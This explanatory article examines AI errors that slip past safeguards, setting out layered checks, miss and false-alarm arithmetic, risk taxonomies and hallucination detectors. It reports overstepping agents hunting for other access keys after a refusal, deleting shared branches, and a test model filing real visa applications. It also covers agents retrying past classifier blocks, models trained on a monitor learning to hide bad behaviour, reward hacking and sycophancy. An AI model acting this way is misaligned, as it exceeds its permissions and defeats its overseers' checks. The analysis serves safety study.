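# AI mistakes that pass a system's own safeguards, and how they differ from intended or malicious harm

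## What is a mistake that passes an AI system's own checks?

An undetected mistake is a wrong or harmful output or action that an AI system did not identify as harmful and that none of its checks flagged. A check is anything meant to catch an error before it does harm: the model's review of its own answer, a filter, a software test, a permission prompt, or a person who reads the result. Examples of undetected mistakes include citing an invented court case in a legal brief and wrongly deleting files.

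Two conditions have to hold together: something went wrong that nobody intended, and no check reacted.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, where the AI system did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences its developer did not intend. In the paper's example, an AI system running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing an outage. The lack of intent separates a mistake from misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with the system, and from misaligned action, where the system knowingly goes against its developer's intent.

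Whether an output is wrong depends on what the system is for. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) judge an AI system's behaviour by the objectives of its design and exclude misuse. They separate errors of commission (doing what the system should not have done) from errors of omission (not doing what it should have done). For example, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas made an error of omission when it stopped for a reversing truck but did not sound its horn, and the truck scraped it. Omissions are hard to catch with a check that inspects actions, because there is no action to inspect.

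If a check flags an error and a person approves the output anyway, the system did detect the mistake, and the failure lies in the person's decision. An error also goes undetected if nobody put a check in place, which seems to be common. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the market-research firm GWI, in which only 29% said that they verify AI outputs most of the time, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

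### The layers of checks

Most AI products have several checks, and an error does harm only if it gets past every one that stands in its way.

The innermost check is the model's own review, in which it rereads its answer and corrects it, either unprompted or because a user or developer asked. According to *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a defence lawyer in a New York trademark suit put a brief through three rounds of AI review before filing it, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. The court found bad faith in his repeated failure to verify his citations, but did not object to his use of AI as such. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's.

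The checks around a model include filters, which compare text with fixed patterns, and classifiers, which are usually second models that judge whether an output or action is acceptable. Claude Code, a coding product from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools, such as by running commands or changing files. In one of its modes, a classifier judges the riskier commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical miss. A user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrites the history of the shared code. The classifier detects the danger but treats the user's words as consent to it.

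Permission rules determine what an agent may do without asking. For example, Claude Code can search and read files freely, but in manual mode it asks before running a command. Users who tire of being asked write their own rules, and a rule that allows every Python command also allows a script that deletes the wrong folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such a rule as practically equal to permission to run any command.

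Tests run the software on prepared cases, usually before a change goes live, and monitors check the running system for signs of trouble. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant agent that had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and 827 further checks of the system's setup. A logging bug saved an error page where the assistant expected news. The model wrote the error up as an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the assistant sent this to its user as a routine digest while every test was passing.

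Human reviewers, the next check, can also miss these mistakes. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an appeal that a US court decided in March 2026, a lawyer filed a brief citing two nonexistent cases that he had copied from another brief. Opposing counsel did not notice them either. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the court called the errors unintentional but criticised both sides.

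Release testing differs from all of these because it takes place before the public has the system and judges the system as a whole rather than a single answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had gone through evaluations on standard datasets, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. The dataset results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave this less weight than the dataset and trial results and launched anyway. It began to withdraw the update within days. This case is borderline because the checks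 did raise a faint alarm.

Safety engineers often picture layers like these as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that move and change shape, and an accident happens when the holes line up (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*). A bug in Claude Code got through several such layers. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change that should have cleared the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after an hour's pause. Instead it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic found the fault after users complained.

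### Misses and false alarms

Each action is either an error or not, and either sets off an alarm or does not, which gives four cases. An error that sets off an alarm is a catch, and one that does not is a miss, or false negative. A harmless action that sets off an alarm is a false alarm, or false positive, and one that does not is normal operation.

Catches and false alarms both leave an alarm on record. Chanda and Banerjee describe a false alarm in eastern China, where a traffic camera's AI mistook a driver's hand scratching his face for a hand holding a phone. He received a notice of an offence, but the authority cancelled the ticket after he complained. A miss leaves no alarm, so its record looks the same as that of normal operation even though something has gone wrong. In another of their cases, a ten-year-old boy's face unlocked his mother's iPhone, and the phone opened just as it would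 have for her.

The basic arithmetic is short:

rate of undetected mistakes = rate of errors × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of real errors that the combined checks fail to catch. In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 10,000 actions, of which 1% are wrong. Its checks catch 90% of the errors, so the miss rate is 10%, and they raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless actions.

| Invented example, 10,000 actions | Alarm | No alarm |
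|---|---|---|
| Error (100) | 90 caught | 10 missed |
| No error (9,900) | about 50 false alarms | about 9,850 let through correctly |

If 1% of 10,000 actions are mistakes and the checks miss 10% of those, ten mistakes get through, a rate of 0.1%. The checks also stop about 50 harmless actions. Of the roughly 9,860 actions that raise no alarm, ten are wrong, or about 1 in 1,000.

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate have different denominators, which are easy to confuse. The miss rate is a share of the errors, which are rare, so a miss rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the output is wrong. The false-alarm rate is a share of the harmless actions, which outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so even a rate of 0.5% produces more than a third of all the alarms in the table.

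Even a rate of 1 undetected mistake per 1,000 actions becomes significant when an agent takes many actions in one task. If the mistakes are independent, a task of 200 actions has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ probability, or about 18%, of containing at least one. The rate also doesn't measure damage, so ten misspelt file names count the same as ten deleted databases.

### Why fewer misses usually mean more false alarms

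Making the checks stricter catches more errors but also stops more of the harmless actions that look like them. Most checks in effect score how suspicious an action is and raise an alarm above some threshold, which the developer can lower to make the check stricter. Errors tend to score higher than harmless actions, but the two groups overlap. For example, the same command to delete a folder may do exactly what the user wanted or cause a disaster.

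Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code illustrates the trade-off between missing dangerous actions and blocking harmless ones. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action, and a slower stage then reasons step by step about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The slower stage can release flagged actions but never checks the ones the filter let pass, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

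At those rates, in the invented example of 100 errors in 10,000 actions, the filter alone would miss about 7 errors and interrupt the agent needlessly about 840 times. Both stages together would miss 17 errors and interrupt it needlessly about 40 times. Adding the second stage therefore avoids 800 needless interruptions but lets ten more mistakes through. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and it may well not be for an agent with access to a company's live database.

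Needless alarms waste time and can also weaken the next check. When the alarm is a prompt to a human, people who see dozens of harmless prompts stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands were probably fine, but a reviewer who nearly always has good reason to approve gets little practice in refusing. To reduce both misses and false alarms, a developer needs a check with more information or better judgement, not just a different threshold for the same check.

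### Why a quiet log is weak evidence of safety

Suppose the operator of the invented agent reviews all of the roughly 140 alarms and confirms that 90 were real errors. The agent may have made 100 errors, as in the table above, and its checks may have missed 10% of them, leaving 10 undetected. It could also have made 180 errors, with a miss rate of 50%, leaving 90 undetected. Both cases produce 90 catches and about 50 false alarms, so their logs would differ by only an alarm or so. The formula requires the error rate and the miss rate separately, but the operator can calculate only the product of the error rate and the share caught from the alarms.

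A log can show fewer alarms because a check has got worse. If the miss rate in the example rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the number of alarms drops from about 140 to about 100, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement. A check that has stopped working altogether raises no alarms. Wu found 67 checks that had reported nothing for months because they were running on empty text.

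These mistakes can also go unreported for a long time. A State Department official confirmed that a model under test at Anthropic had submitted 19 real visa applications to the department's live website in August 2025, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic told officials fourteen months later, in October 2026. The company says it found most of its cases of this kind by rereading transcripts, in a review that began in July 2026 and at first covered only cybersecurity tests. A count of such incidents in the spring of 2026 would probably have been far too low.

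According to older research into industrial accidents that Williams and Yampolskiy draw on, a long period without incidents also makes people complacent, and daily practice drifts away from the written procedure. An organisation may then relax its checks because of a good safety record that those checks produced.

Collections of known failures also leave out those that nobody noticed. Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures, which suggests that most AI harm is accidental, though the database includes only failures that somebody reported. Wu's study covers 22 incidents in eight weeks, with failures staying silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu could include an incident only after its investigation was complete, so the count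 omits any failure that was still silent when the study ended.

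## How do mistakes differ from misuse, attack and misaligned action?

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer database. The agent may have mistaken the database for a test copy. Its user may have wanted the data gone and told it to delete everything. An outsider may have planted the instruction in a file that the agent read. Or the agent may have learned in training to remove whatever slows its work. The damage is the same in each case, but each needs a different remedy. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to know who intended the harm, if anyone did, and what information the system was acting on.

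### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues, whose definition of a mistake opened the previous section, sort the harms of AI into four areas.

| Risk area | What happens | What drives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system do harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile person | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | The AI system | The system gives confident answers that it knows are wrong |
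| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing it | A complicated world | The system overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one could have prevented it by acting differently | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

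Shah and colleagues set two conditions for a mistake besides the system's ignorance of the harm. The user must not have asked for the harm, because that would be misuse. The sequence of outputs must also be short enough that the system's circumstances stay roughly constant, which excludes slow structural harms. The power-grid example meets both conditions, since nobody wanted an outage and the overload happened quickly.

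DeepMind has no separate area for attacks by outsiders. Misuse is the closest match, but someone who hijacks an agent through instructions hidden on a web page is not the agent's user, so the case does not quite fit DeepMind's wording. Shah and colleagues describe the areas as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They expect many real cases to be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, and they recommend combining the remedies for each area involved.

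### What counts as knowing

The line between a mistake and misalignment depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system knows the reason for a harm if it could in principle have predicted that reason, because the reason is present in the model or its training. They call such a reason intrinsic. The model doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to predict it.

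An extrinsic reason for a mistake lies in the system's surroundings. In the paper's example, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but it is a mistake because the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. It is also a mistake when a system makes a poor medical decision because it sees only the digital records and the doctors passed on the crucial fact by word of mouth.

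Under this broad sense of "know", misalignment covers much more than deceit. Shah and colleagues' examples include a lending model that rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups, and an assistant that agrees with whatever view the user expresses. By this definition, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was misaligned, even though OpenAI did not intend the flattery and the model need not have had any plan.

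The test is hard to apply even to the paper's own examples. Shah and colleagues cite, as a present-day mistake, an AI system that took a sarcastic suggestion to put glue on pizza as serious advice. But a large language model has almost certainly learned from its training text that people should not eat glue, and would probably answer correctly if asked. The reason for the bad advice was therefore at least partly intrinsic, which would make this a case of misalignment. Yet the system did not know, in the ordinary sense of the word, that it was giving harmful advice, because it failed to apply the relevant knowledge it had.

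The distinction also affects what a developer has to examine. According to Shah and colleagues, a developer can assess misalignment on a given input by examining only the model, because the cause is inside it. To find mistakes, a developer also has to examine the setting in which the model works, because studying the model alone would not reveal facts such as the funeral in the example of the joking system.

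### Where overeager actions fall

Anthropic designed the classifier for Claude Code around four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour:** the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistake:** the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach, for example because it takes a shared resource for a test copy.
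- **Prompt injection:** an outsider hijacks the agent with instructions planted in a file, a web page or the output of a tool.
- **Misaligned model:** the agent pursues a goal of its own.

What Anthropic calls honest mistakes are also mistakes under DeepMind's definition, because the agent lacks a fact about its surroundings. Overeager actions are harder to classify. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent was refused access partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access keys without asking the user. It could have worked out that nobody had given it those keys for this task. If its training rewarded finishing tasks and rarely penalised using borrowed keys, the reason for the action is intrinsic, and the action is misaligned under DeepMind's definition. If the search caused harm only because of a company rule the agent had no way of knowing,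 it was a mistake.

An example from DeepMind suggests that it would count many overeager actions as misaligned. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the blog post that introduced the DeepMind paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. They call this misalignment, but under Anthropic's scheme it looks like overeager behaviour, because the system is still pursuing the user's goal and has none of its own.

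The choice of definition can change what a company reports. When Anthropic described the classifier, it said it did not see misaligned models in practice. Its log recorded agents deleting shared branches (parallel versions of a project's code), uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and trying to alter a live database. Anthropic attributed all of these to overeagerness, but a reader who applied DeepMind's definition could well count some of them as misaligned.

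Anthropic's categories of honest mistakes and overeager actions can be hard to separate. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This was an honest mistake if the agent believed the job was the user's, but overeager if it recognised that it was guessing and went ahead. The command would be the same in both cases, and Anthropic's classifier is meant to block it regardless.

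### Older ways of dividing errors

The psychologist James Reason classified people's unsafe acts by their intentions in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for instance by pressing the wrong button. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they carry out their plan correctly, but the plan is wrong. In a violation, they deliberately break a rule, usually to save time or get the job done. Reason treated sabotage, where the person wants to cause damage, separately.

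The same types can describe what agents do, if "intention" is taken loosely. An agent that means to delete a temporary folder but enters the wrong path makes a slip, and one that loses track of an instruction during a long session has a lapse. An agent that deletes shared branches because it misunderstood "clean up old branches" makes a mistake in Reason's sense. DeepMind's category of mistakes can include all three.

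An overeager agent that recognises a limit and crosses it to finish the task is closer to committing a violation than an error, like a mechanic who skips an inspection so that a plane can leave on time. Reason's distinction matters because errors and violations need different remedies. Better information helps someone who has misunderstood the situation, but does little for a mechanic who knows the inspection is required and thinks it can wait. Changing the mechanic's behaviour takes different incentives or a barrier that makes the shortcut impossible.

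*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an early list from Microsoft and Harvard, describes 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and 6 unintended ones, in which the system produces a result that is formally correct but unsafe. An intentional and an unintended failure can look identical. An attacker can add noise to an X-ray image so that a healthy scan looks abnormal, but ordinary noise or poor contrast can also make an image classifier fail. In 7 of the 11 kinds of attack, the attacker breaks no access rule in the traditional sense and only sends the system an image or a query, as any user would. An access log would often not help an investigator tell such an attack from an accident.

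Researchers also disagree about how to classify systems that exploit flaws in their own tasks. Siva Kumar and colleagues count reward hacking, in which a system exploits the difference between the reward it receives and what its designers wanted, as an unintended failure. Shah and colleagues treat much the same behaviour as a source of misalignment. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents and identified only two in which the AI could be seen as a malicious agent. One of these was a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players. A count of "unintended" failures can therefore include or exclude a large group of cases, depending on whose classification it uses.

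Car makers use separate safety standards for different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks.

Most mistakes by language models resemble the blinded camera. When a model invents a court case, no component has broken, so a search for a fault would find nothing. ISO 21448 also uses "misuse" differently from AI safety researchers. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too heavily on an assistance system, where nobody intends harm.

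Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also separates errors from attacks in its requirements for high-risk AI systems. One paragraph requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve it. Another requires resilience to attempts by outsiders to change the system's behavior by exploiting its weaknesses, for example by corrupting its training data. An overeager agent is not an outsider, so its actions presumably count as errors, although the wording fits them poorly.

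### Why an attacker is harder to stop

Mistakes and attacks need separate treatment because an attacker looks for a gap in a check and then uses it repeatedly, whereas a mistake gets through only by chance.

Suppose a check misses 1% of bad actions. If an agent makes 1,000 errors of the usual kinds, about ten get through. An attacker who tries 300 independent variations of a bad action has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that the check misses, and can then repeat it until somebody closes the gap. The check would then miss nearly everything this attacker does, even though it would still miss only 1% of typical bad actions.

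A developer can estimate how many mistakes will get past a check by testing it on typical errors. If the check catches all of 3,000 representative errors, its true miss rate is probably below 0.1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This result is much weaker evidence that the check will stop attackers, who need only one gap anywhere in it. Protection against them depends on how much effort it takes to find one. For this reason, Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams, who attack a system to test it, advantages that real attackers may lack, such as full knowledge of the defences.

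An estimate based on typical cases is reliable only while those cases remain typical. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI agents learned to avoid lava in a simulation but failed after researchers moved the lava slightly. They also cite researchers who criticize developers for concentrating on attackers and neglecting ordinary conditions. For example, a driverless car may be more likely to encounter a stop sign blown down by the wind than one subtly altered by an attacker.

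Shah and colleagues argue that defences strong enough to stop adversaries should also prevent harm from mistakes. That seems right for barriers that block an action whatever the reason for it, such as denying the agent permission to delete a database. It is more doubtful for checks that judge whether an action is suspicious. Anthropic finds overeager actions hard to catch because the agent's reasoning is not hostile and its action looks like sensible problem-solving.

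Anthropic's test results suggest that this difficulty is real. The full classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out of the company, many of them disguised. The comparison is rough because one set is real and the other synthetic, and the 17% rests on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Even the low end is well above 5.7%, so good results against simulated data theft are not a reliable guide to how many mistakes a check will miss.

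### How a system can find the gaps without malice

The distinction between an attacker who searches for a way past the check and a mistake that happens by chance no longer holds if the system's training or task rewards it for passing the check.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a check catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model to avoid whatever the check flags. If training removes those 90 errors and leaves the others alone, only the ten that the check misses remain. The model makes fewer errors, but the check's miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%. Training can also produce new errors that the check misses, if these are easier to learn than doing the task properly. Both can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever passes the check.

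Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system that earns a reward for every code change its developers put into use. It learns to write efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, even though subtle problems will appear later. They also suggest not training a system on a monitor's verdicts, since the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. To get a meaningful miss rate, a developer has to measure it with checks that were not used in training.

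An agent can also search for gaps while it is working. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another approach. This is useful when the block was a false alarm or a safer approach exists, but each new attempt is also another chance for the classifier to miss something. If an agent made three attempts at the same harmful result, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because similar commands usually get similar verdicts. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user.

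These cases fall between a mistake and an attack. Nobody intends harm, but the errors concentrate where the checks miss them, as they do under attack. A check is therefore likely to miss more of these errors than its miss rate on typical errors suggests.

### Does calling it an accident hide who is responsible?

Dragan and colleagues use "accidents" for DeepMind's third area, which the paper calls "mistakes". Krueger (2023) objects to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about risks to humanity's survival. He argues that it excuses the people who develop and deploy a dangerous system, when they should have known better and good intentions are no excuse. In the discussion below the post, he writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He expects reckless and negligent deployment, and regards most of the risk as structural, like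 climate change.

Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, disagreed in the same discussion. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that if people drop the structural view, they will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers towards less caution.

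Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of a word. DeepMind groups harms by the remedies they need, not by who deserves blame. An agent might delete a database because of a fact nobody could have foreseen, or because its developer ignored three warnings. Either way, the deletion would be a mistake by the agent and might need the same technical fix, but a court would treat the two developers very differently.

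A classification can also record blame separately from the source of a failure. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a scheme with one column for the source, such as a design flaw, and another for the kind of agency behind it: accidental, negligent, innocuous or malicious. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) objects that the word "misuse" implies a deliberate act and so leaves out many failures that come from oversights.

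But grouping harms by remedy can still mislead if investigators look only for technical remedies. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that both "accident" and "misuse" draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that behaved unexpectedly or the person who abused it. Often the causes go back further, and the harm could have been prevented earlier.

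Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that braking for false alarms would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

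Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which made structural risks its fourth area. Yet the Uber crash would not count as a structural risk under the paper's definition, because a single change, switching the brake back on, would have prevented it. The engineers would still have been under pressure, and might have disabled some other safety feature. Better computer vision would not have helped, since the car detected the pedestrian in time.

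## Why does a model often fail to notice its own error?

The model's own review of its answer is the first check on an error, but it is a weak one because the model relies on the same learned knowledge to write the answer and to judge it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and picking among the likely ones. If training has left the model with the wrong date for a battle, it gives that date a high probability both when it writes the answer and when it rereads it. This can happen without any malfunction in the computation, so the error may produce no internal warning sign.

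Other errors can show up when a model is asked the same question again. Sometimes a model has no good answer and picks one of many poor ones, and it would pick differently on another run. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A user who asked only once would have seen one date and no sign of doubt.

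### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model to state it, looking up the probability the model assigned to its answer, or repeating the question to see how much the answers vary. These measures can disagree, for example when a model writes "certainly" before a name it assigned a probability of 40%.

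Even a perfectly calibrated model makes errors it can't single out. If it gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, about 50 are wrong, and its confidence is the same for those 50 as for the other 950. If an overconfident model also reports 95% confidence but only 75% of its 1,000 answers are correct, a check that passes everything above 90% confidence lets 250 errors through. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which every model tested was overconfident, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

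Some errors follow from the way models first learn. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing correct statements with the simpler task of telling correct statements from wrong ones in an equal mix of both. They turn the model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they prove that, roughly,

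rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors in its judgements

A model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its rate of misjudging whether statements are correct. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore be wrong in at least about 20% of what it writes about them. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small if the model is well calibrated and there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones. Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

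The inequality implies that a model that judges badly also writes badly, but not the reverse. A model that writes badly may still judge well, so a review can in principle catch an error that the model made while writing.

Later training can reduce errors, for instance by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but it can also worsen calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

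### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model with no information about someone's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date and nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that optimising models for such scores trains them to state guesses as if they were facts. They examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, gives credit for a software fix that passes the tests, but none when a model reports that it could not find a fix.

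They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60% confident, the best response changes as the target rises:

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best response |
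|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual scoring. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks, which probably varies between developers. New scoring would also do little about errors the model is sure of. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer would give that answer at every target in the table.

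### Semantic entropy, a detector of disagreement

If a model is guessing, repeating the question should reveal it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a detector for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they repeated the same question about what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

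The detector works in three steps:

1. It puts the same question to the model several times (ten in the main experiments), with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer implies the other, and two answers belong to the same group if the implication holds in both directions. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group.
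3. It computes the entropy over the groups, which is a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

The formula is

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the probability of each group and the sum runs over all groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The standard version calculates *p* from the probabilities that the model gave to its answers. A simpler version, which Farquhar and colleagues found to work about as well, uses the share of the answers that fall into each group.

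Take an invented case in which a user asks when a bridge opened, and ten attempts produce four different years:

| Answer | Times given | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 1932 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1928 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1935 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **1.28** |

With ten answers, the entropy can range from 0 nats, if they all agree, to about 2.30 nats, if they all differ. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold for flagging a question. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the detector flags this question, even if one of the four years is right.

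Now suppose the model answers "1931" all ten times, but the bridge opened in 1937. There is only one group, *p* is 1, and the entropy is 0, so the wrong answer passes. Ten correct answers would also score 0, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Disagreement between samples can reveal arbitrary errors but not consistent ones, a limit Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

The detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.70. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, so it still ranked about one pair in five the wrong way round. It can also raise false alarms when it groups answers by meaning too strictly. When a model gave the full date of a television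 service's launch in some answers and only the year in others, the detector counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in 15 further samples. The AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This drop follows almost from the definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning between samples, and they had selected these errors for agreement.

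Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked the same question again, are harder to detect than errors that vary, even for detectors that don't rely on agreement between answers. The best of these detectors, probes of the model's internal activity, scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on varying ones. On science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for newer models, consistent errors will make up a growing share of the errors that remain, and repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding signals from the internal activity of a second model, which works to the extent that the two models make different errors.

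### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model may make the same error consistently because it learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that this can't explain. The model had to answer a trivia question correctly in all six attempts, then get it wrong when a short preamble came before it. One preamble imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and another told a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob. The model's certainty in the wrong answer also had to exceed a threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

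Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts passed the certainty threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make it more confident in its errors. About 20% of these errors had a probability of 0.5 or more in the basic version of Mistral, a small open model, and 0.9 or more in the version trained to follow instructions. The two preambles tended to produce confident errors on the same questions. For basic Mistral on one set of trivia, the overlap was 28%, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

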